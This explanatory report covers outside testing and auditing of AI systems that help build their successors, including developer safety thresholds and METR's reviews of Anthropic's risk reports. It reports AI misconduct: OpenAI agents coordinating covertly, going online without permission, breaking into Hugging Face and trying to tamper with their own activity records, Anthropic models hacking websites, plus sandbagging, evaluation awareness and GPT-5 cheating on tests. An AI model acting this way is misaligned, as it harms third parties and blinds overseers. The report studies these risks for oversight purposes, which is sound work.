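# Independent testing and auditing of AI systems that can rapidly increase their own capabilities

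## How an AI system can gain capability after it has been tested

In independent testing of AI, people who do not work for a developer examine the developer and its AI systems. Their basic tool is the evaluation, a test or study of what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it reports its own mistakes. Developers run evaluations too. An audit is broader and, by definition, requires an outsider, who uses non-public information to check a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard.

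A test result describes one AI system at one time. A crash test of one car holds for every car of the same design, but both parts of an AI system can change after the test. One part is the model, a large set of numbers that training has adjusted to produce useful text or code. The other is the software around the model, which passes it instructions, gives it tools and stores its notes. People can improve the software without changing the model, train the model further, or use the model to help build a better one. In each case, the system in use may be more capable than the one the testers measured.

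### Helping to build a successor

AI research is a series of tasks, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists as choosing research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running the experiments and analysing the results. A model that does some of these tasks well speeds up the development of the next model. The tested model does not change, but its successor is more capable and has not yet been tested.

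Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests each new release by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to get the same result in less time. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These figures come from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how much of its research it has handed over to Claude. The account warns against reading the 52 as a real-world gain in training speed, since much depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison between models a year apart is more informative.

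Models help build their successors today, but Anthropic says nobody has reached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors that then do the same. People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust.

The timing of tests matters because of internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model, often before public release or without one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes researchers who start using new models for their own work before release. An evaluation due only at public release can therefore come after the model has helped develop the next one.

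### Better surroundings for the same model

A fixed model can do more when it gets better tools, a memory, more computing power or other agents to work with. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Tools are the simplest case. At the time of the 2025 workshop, models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Some participants took this as a sign of limited intelligence. Others blamed the software that connected the model to the screen, and expected performance to jump as soon as somebody wrote a better version. If the second group was right, a test with the existing software would have understated what the model could do.

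Working with other agents can make a larger difference to what an AI system can do. In a July 2026 case, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 internal agents working on evaluations of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. The evaluation was designed for single agents without internet access, and a score for a lone agent does not describe what a large group with internet access can do.

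Anthropic reports a more welcome example, in which a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic gives no figure for one agent working alone, so it is hard to say how much sharing findings contributed.

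Memory was the least developed of the possible additions at the time of the workshop. Toner and colleagues write that systems could draw only on their training data and whatever a user supplied for the task, and could not build up skill over time as a person does. A system that gained such a memory after its evaluation could get better at a job by doing it, without a new model or an announcement.

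Testers sometimes try to allow for later gains in capability. When Anthropic judged in February 2026 whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, quotes the wording, which had a three-month horizon and allowed for "modest scaffolding or tooling improvements". Scaffolding is the software around a model. The allowance is sensible, but it is a guess about what engineers will invent, and it covers only modest improvements.

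### Changes to the model itself

A developer can also keep training a model after it has been tested. Training a new model from scratch can take three months or more, but Chan, Winter and colleagues mention that developers could avoid this wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, the shorter rounds of training that follow the main training run. Test results from March may therefore no longer describe the model in May.

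More radically, a system could alter its own software while in use, though there is less evidence for this than for the other ways a system can gain capability after testing. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, describes the closest recorded example, a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits code, trains a model with it, and keeps or discards the change, without a human involved in each round. But this improves the model being trained, and Field does not describe the agent rewriting itself. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, in their 2026 accounts of how they use AI in research, describes a model that retrains itself in ordinary use.

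### From Good's argument to the developers' figures

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

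AI developers now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues. Because code is only part of the work, Anthropic published a wider measure in September 2026, which grades research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but no task reached full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a human supervised.

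OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures agents' work in eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI also considers it has met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

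These figures show that the use of AI in AI research is large and rising fast, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast the research itself is moving. Anthropic's engineers were each adding 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with the newest model as they would with no AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The 26 per cent figure has a different weakness, which is that Claude helped to measure its own contribution. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude assigned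 the grades. OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours, and OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what they produced.

Testers would most like to know the AI research acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up AI progress. Outsiders have only begun to estimate it. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

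### Why many researchers expect gradual change

Many people in the field accept all of the above and still do not expect an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen voiced doubts about explosive growth, so at least eleven held both views. Only two dismissed the idea of self-improving AI altogether.

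The doubts were mostly about bottlenecks. Eleven interviewees brought up computing power and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One scientist at a leading AI company objected to the idea that somebody will get self-improvement working on a single day, saying "to me, it seems much more gradual." Company researchers tended to see a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample was small and not random (182 people received an invitation), and the interviews took place before most of the growth in the developers' figures. Some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since. But their argument was about what happens after AI does most of the routine work, so the rise in AI's share of that work does not refute it.

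Toner and colleagues sort the possibilities into four models:

- In the explosion model, AI takes over an ever larger part of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and the remaining obstacles soon fall.
- In the fizzle model automation also spreads, but each round of research yields too little to keep the process going, and capability levels off early.
- In the Amdahl's law model, the parts of the work that AI cannot do set the pace for the whole.
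- In the expanding pie model, progress keeps calling for new kinds of human contribution, so people stay central even if things move fast.

Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it is sped up. If AI makes four-fifths of the work ten times faster and the other fifth takes as long as before, the job takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its four-fifths instantly, the job would be only 5 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

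Those who take an explosion seriously reply that the untouched fifth may not stay untouched. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, ask what would happen once AI did all the research. Better AI would then add research labour, but each new advance would also take more labour than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. The balance between these effects is measured by *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Estimates from past data on three subfields of AI research centre between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

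That condition is very uncertain. The data are limited, and the calculation assumes full automation of AI research, which nobody has achieved. Computing power could also be a limit. If experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion in capability. It is unknown whether they do. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, strikes about the right balance. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far this would accelerate capability.

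This disagreement may not be resolved in time to guide the design of tests, so the tests have to work under either view. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away the other's evidence. Those who expect an explosion can treat a bottleneck as temporary, and those who expect bottlenecks to persist can treat a newly automated task as unusually easy. A careful test at each release might be enough if Amdahl's law governs, but the same test could be out of date within weeks if the explosion model is right.

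### Who does the testing

Today most of the testing follows rules that developers wrote for themselves. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, which state which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The levels that trigger action are called capability thresholds, and laws can also set them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and OpenAI then required staff to run it only in research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of that reduction. The threshold changed what the company did, but OpenAI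 wrote the threshold, gathered the evidence and chose the response.

A developer may choose its own outside evaluator, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, as Chan and Huamani note, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Even an honest evaluator in this position can depend on the company for its next invitation. The alternative is an evaluator that the developer can neither choose nor dismiss. Chan, Winter and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, and suggest that governments could require accredited auditors or public bodies to evaluate AI systems before internal deployment. Accreditation alone would not give an auditor this independence, since a company might still be free to pick the accredited firm it liked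 best.

People disagree about who should evaluate these systems. Some favour the developers, who know their systems best and can test them at any time. Others favour outside evaluators invited by the company, because they provide a second opinion and can still see confidential evidence. A third group prefers government-licensed private auditors, or insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk. The rest favour governments, which can demand access.

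People disagree about whether auditors report something different when the company they are auditing pays them, and whether outsiders can measure the growth in capability when the company holds nearly all the evidence. They also disagree about who decides what the public gets to read, how long a finding holds for a system that keeps changing, and who has to act on a bad finding.

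## Developers testing their own systems, and what outside reviewers found

### The case for leaving it to the developer

A developer's staff can test a model months before anyone outside has heard of it. They have unfinished versions from training, the training records, and colleagues who use the model all day. Anthropic's staff, for example, noticed a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of a model and took steps against it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the episode only because Anthropic shared internal material and METR asked for more detail. An outsider with only the finished model would have had little reason to look for it.

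Testing that began only at public release would miss models that developers never release. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its current models are) covers one such unreleased system, called Model 2. According to the AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and plans to use it only internally.

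Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI restricted its model Astra in August 2026 with only preliminary evidence, and it did not have to persuade another organisation or wait for a report.

Secrecy also makes outside review difficult. To judge how much AI speeds up AI research, an evaluator has to see training methods and internal measurements that would help a rival go faster. Anthropic removed much of this material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sharing such material with an evaluator also creates another place it could be stolen from. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems for weaknesses.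 METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

The developer is responsible for deciding whether to release a model and for repairing the damage if that decision was wrong. Its staff may do less checking themselves if they believe an outside auditor has already done it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most advanced models, also holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems and development processes so well. It says outsiders can confirm the developer's work by rerunning tests or checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. They can also make the evidence more robust by applying their own methods, and supplement the developer's staff with specialist knowledge or more people.

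The Forum fairly points out that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. But its position lets developers decide how much scrutiny they get. The Forum suggests that a limited check may be enough for a model far from any capability threshold, while a model close to one might need more. The developer initially judges how close the model is, so a developer that underestimates its model's capabilities will also ask for too little outside testing.

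Developers sometimes underestimate their own systems, even though they know them better than anyone else. *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), from the newsletter X-Risk Daily, reports that OpenAI was surprised in July when its own agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. The break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Mowshowitz recounts that the company found that models in one evaluation had had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and had hacked real websites in three cases. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic had also failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic published both failures itself, which counts in its favour, but for months its inside knowledge had not been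 enough to find them.

### From a threshold to a verdict

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds to judge whether their systems can automate research, but the thresholds measure different things.

Anthropic's threshold, as quoted by the technology news site SiliconANGLE, is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates." METR calls this an early-warning threshold because a company could cross it while the risk of catastrophe was still low. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident of this than before. In November it said it had reached the threshold.

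The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

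Google DeepMind also has two levels, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it. Its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch estimates a roughly 31 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching either level before the end of 2027.

The same facts can therefore lead to different verdicts, so when a company says it has not reached a threshold, readers need to know which one it means. A company whose research had sped up twofold would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would be far short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's critical level. Whether it had reached OpenAI's high level would depend on how its researchers worked with the model, which cannot be determined from the overall speedup alone.

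After setting a threshold, the developer tests the model against it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company had automated tests of research and engineering skill, but most had become saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguished a fairly capable model from a very capable one. High scores therefore did not show whether Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, though low scores would have been good evidence that it could not.

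Anthropic therefore relied on its survey of 16 staff. Eleven thought it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and five gave some other answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

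The risk report turned this result into an argument:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and serves as an early indicator for other fields.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field is therefore very low.

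Other people inside the company may check the argument before publication. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote an internal review. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of its own misalignment, meaning a tendency to act in ways that people would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust also had the power to request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

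By August the evidence had become harder to interpret. Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated, and the other measures gave conflicting results. On a measure of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, apparently a big step up from 54.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. But on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of ordinary progress. He suspects, perhaps rightly, that the index underrates Model 2, because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a broad range of skills. When developers test their own systems, they also decide how much weight to give each result.

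The developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research between the February and August reports. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He worries more that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, any leading developer would rewrite the threshold or find another way to avoid it. He also expects that a developer would treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hadn't. Outsiders have little besides the developer's record to test these predictions about its character.

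### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's record of testing its own systems is unusually open to inspection, because the company has repeatedly let METR read and comment on its risk reports before or after publication. METR mostly checked the reasoning and asked for the evidence behind it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a holistic review, and warns that documents describe how developers designed a system, which may differ from how it runs.

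**The 2025 pilot.** *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* covered the state of the company's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic wrote it, its first such report, as practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety framework. The report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that help bring about a later catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or planting hidden flaws in code for the benefit of a future model. Anthropic claimed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave three main reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

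METR saw the full report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests for misalignment, and the evidence the company had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. It interviewed key employees, gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the first of the three reasons and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It worried most that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without spelling them out in its written reasoning, in which case Anthropic's tests could miss them. It also disagreed with Anthropic about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Anthropic thought a scheming model would gain little from this, because looking weak would give it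 fewer opportunities to do harm. METR replied that such a model might sandbag to mislead researchers about how fast AI was advancing, and wait for a better opportunity. If a model did this, developers measuring their own progress would believe they were further from a threshold than they were.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had rewritten passages of its report in response. METR considered none of the remaining issues serious enough to overturn the report's conclusion.

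**The Opus 4.6 sabotage report.** In February 2026 Anthropic again called the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible, this time for a stronger model. It gave METR an unredacted version of the report and other internal materials. METR (2026) again accepted the conclusion, but had more complaints about the reasoning. It thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, because a model that notices may behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

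METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that did not come from Anthropic's report.

METR's harshest review covered the February 2026 section on automated research, which contained the argument about Opus 4.6 and the entry-level researcher. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It had access to the public report, a supplement describing the evidence in more detail, an internal review, the staff survey questions, and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. It also used answers to more than two dozen questions from its earlier review of the sabotage report.

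The survey was much of the problem, because its lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who saw no chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would tick the same box as somebody who put the chance at 45 per cent. Even if all 16 respondents had ticked it, they could all have thought the chance was nearly even, so the result would have been very weak support for a claim of very low risk.

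The survey was also likely to attract reassuring answers. Its title mentioned the safety level at stake, and its introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule that level in or out. The table containing the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressured the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of what programmers say about AI's effect on their work.

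Anthropic also clearly erred in counting one of the five among those who thought the model did not meet the threshold. This person never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. When METR objected, Anthropic agreed to correct the text. METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that anticipated the corrections, and recommended that readers use the first.

METR's objection to the structure of the argument is, I think it fair to say, more important than any of this.

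Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. But an AI system could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analysing all the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic's test would still count such a system as low-risk. METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for fields such as biology or computer security.

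Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original report.

This is a reasonable way to judge a model that many people use, but it would not work for Model 2, which has no public users to report what it can do. The method is also slow. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had the stronger Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

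METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. The review of the section on automated research went much deeper, drawing on the private version of the report and extensive other data that METR was also using to measure separately how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

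METR had both versions, so it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In public, Anthropic reported a marked speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In private, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

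The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate. But 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent below 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that finely. METR's own later estimate was also about 2, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A reader of the public version would probably have imagined a comfortable margin below the threshold, when Anthropic privately thought the true figure might be above it. However, the public report did admit to less confidence than before, and Anthropic's private doubts included the possibility that the estimate was too high as well as too low.

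In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's measurement and the wording of Anthropic's policy.

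### Whether the developer was biased

METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk judgement in the pilot, the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and both sections on automated research. It never found that the company had called a dangerous model safe.

However, most of the errors behind those verdicts made Anthropic's models look less capable, or its research slower, than the evidence warranted. The missing answer was counted as a no, and the survey gave respondents no way to distinguish a moderate risk from a tiny one. Only the worrying answers were rechecked, and the public wording in August sounded safer than the private wording.

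Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. A reviewer checking the claim that a risk is low will naturally look for reasons it might be higher, and has less reason to list places where the developer overstated it. Anthropic also left out evidence that would have helped its case. In correspondence about the February report, it gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model, scores on a capabilities index and examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6. METR considered these meaningful evidence of lower risk, and a company intent on reassuring the public would surely have published them. Anthropic also supplied the survey questions and told METR about the missing answer. It seems more likely that Anthropic's staff expected a reassuring result and did not question it enough than that they were hiding something.

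These reviews don't show how well other developers test their own systems, because Anthropic volunteered. A company with weak evidence or bad news has less reason to invite a reviewer. Anthropic's staff also knew that METR would read their work, which may have made them more careful. Both effects suggest that unreviewed self-testing is probably worse than these reviews make it look, though how much worse is unknown.

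Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the February section on automated research. It did not do so, even though the review was unflattering. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. Still, readers who see only published reviews cannot be sure that they are typical.

METR's agreement is also less independent than it may sound, because much of its evidence comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how good the model was at AI research. It relied primarily on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. If Anthropic had made a mistake in the benchmark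 scores, METR might well have repeated it.

### Reviews at other developers

METR has done related work elsewhere, but little of it tests a developer's own verdict in the same way. The closest is its review of the methods OpenAI used for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so the developer's tests beforehand matter more than usual. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on the experiments OpenAI ran under its Preparedness Framework, along with what OpenAI had done in response. That review covered how OpenAI ran its experiments, whereas the Anthropic reviews also assessed whether the final conclusion about risk was right.

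METR evaluated GPT-5 itself before release. It used AI to read the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though METR often caught it cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", similar to the one Anthropic later completed for the pilot. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR had to trust these answers, so the evaluation was partly self-testing too.

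The widest comparison so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside a company might start operating outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, so Anthropic is not the only developer willing to let outsiders examine its internal use of AI. But METR wrote this assessment itself rather than reviewing the companies' own assessments. Its list of publications up to November 2026 includes no review of a risk report by any developer except Anthropic, so it does not show whether the mistakes in Anthropic's reports are typical of the industry.

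## Outside evaluators working inside the company by invitation

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it started from documents Anthropic had written. It could ask for more material, but only if it knew or guessed that the material existed. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access close to an employee's, has less need to guess because they can search internal records, try unreleased models and hear staff concerns.

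### The case for being inside

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that the developer has finished training and is about to release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues that this comes too late and covers too little. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. For instance, a misaligned model could corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model. Evaluators can't learn from testing the model whether the company monitors every place it runs, or what staff do when they see something strange. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An evaluator inside the company could read what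 the model did in ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test.

Timing matters most for AI systems that speed up their own development. If the company's researchers start using a new model months before release, an embedded evaluator could start testing it in the same week.

Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which it says testing of the final checkpoint could not have caught. Apollo is right about the timing, but the example supports embedding less than it seems to. The break-in surprised OpenAI's own employees, despite their access. Anthropic discovered that its own models had hacked real websites only when it searched its records after OpenAI's incident. An embedded evaluator might have missed both incidents too. Outsiders do have the advantage that their whole job is to look for trouble, and they may be freer to report it. Apollo also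 has an interest in embedding, since it says it has been taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

Two short exercises are better evidence. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. In both cases, one or two visitors found problems that the company had missed despite its strong interest in finding them first.

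Evaluators were asking for better access long before this. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the team's conclusion at the time that it would have to test the final version of the model, and do its own extra training on it, before it could judge the risks reliably. METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal and said evaluators needed "formal arrangements and access commitments".

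### A one-month pilot at four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to regularly assess whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first assessment, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

METR assessed the companies themselves, without tying the work to any release. It examined the AI agents each company was using internally during a fixed window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so a company had to show METR its agents even if it had nothing to release that month.

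Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR ran its own tests on the models and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its secrets METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments, but they had no right to approve the text. Some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right.

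METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR acknowledged that it had made major concessions to get this access, and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and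 many smaller decisions. It rarely pushed back on redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in this list suggests that they are wrong. But the concessions all favour the companies. One commenter on METR's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Readers get little help in working out which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, which is probably what a customer or regulator would most like to know.

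### Amodei's proposal and the White House Accord

In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the entire internet.

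Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require other companies to do the same.

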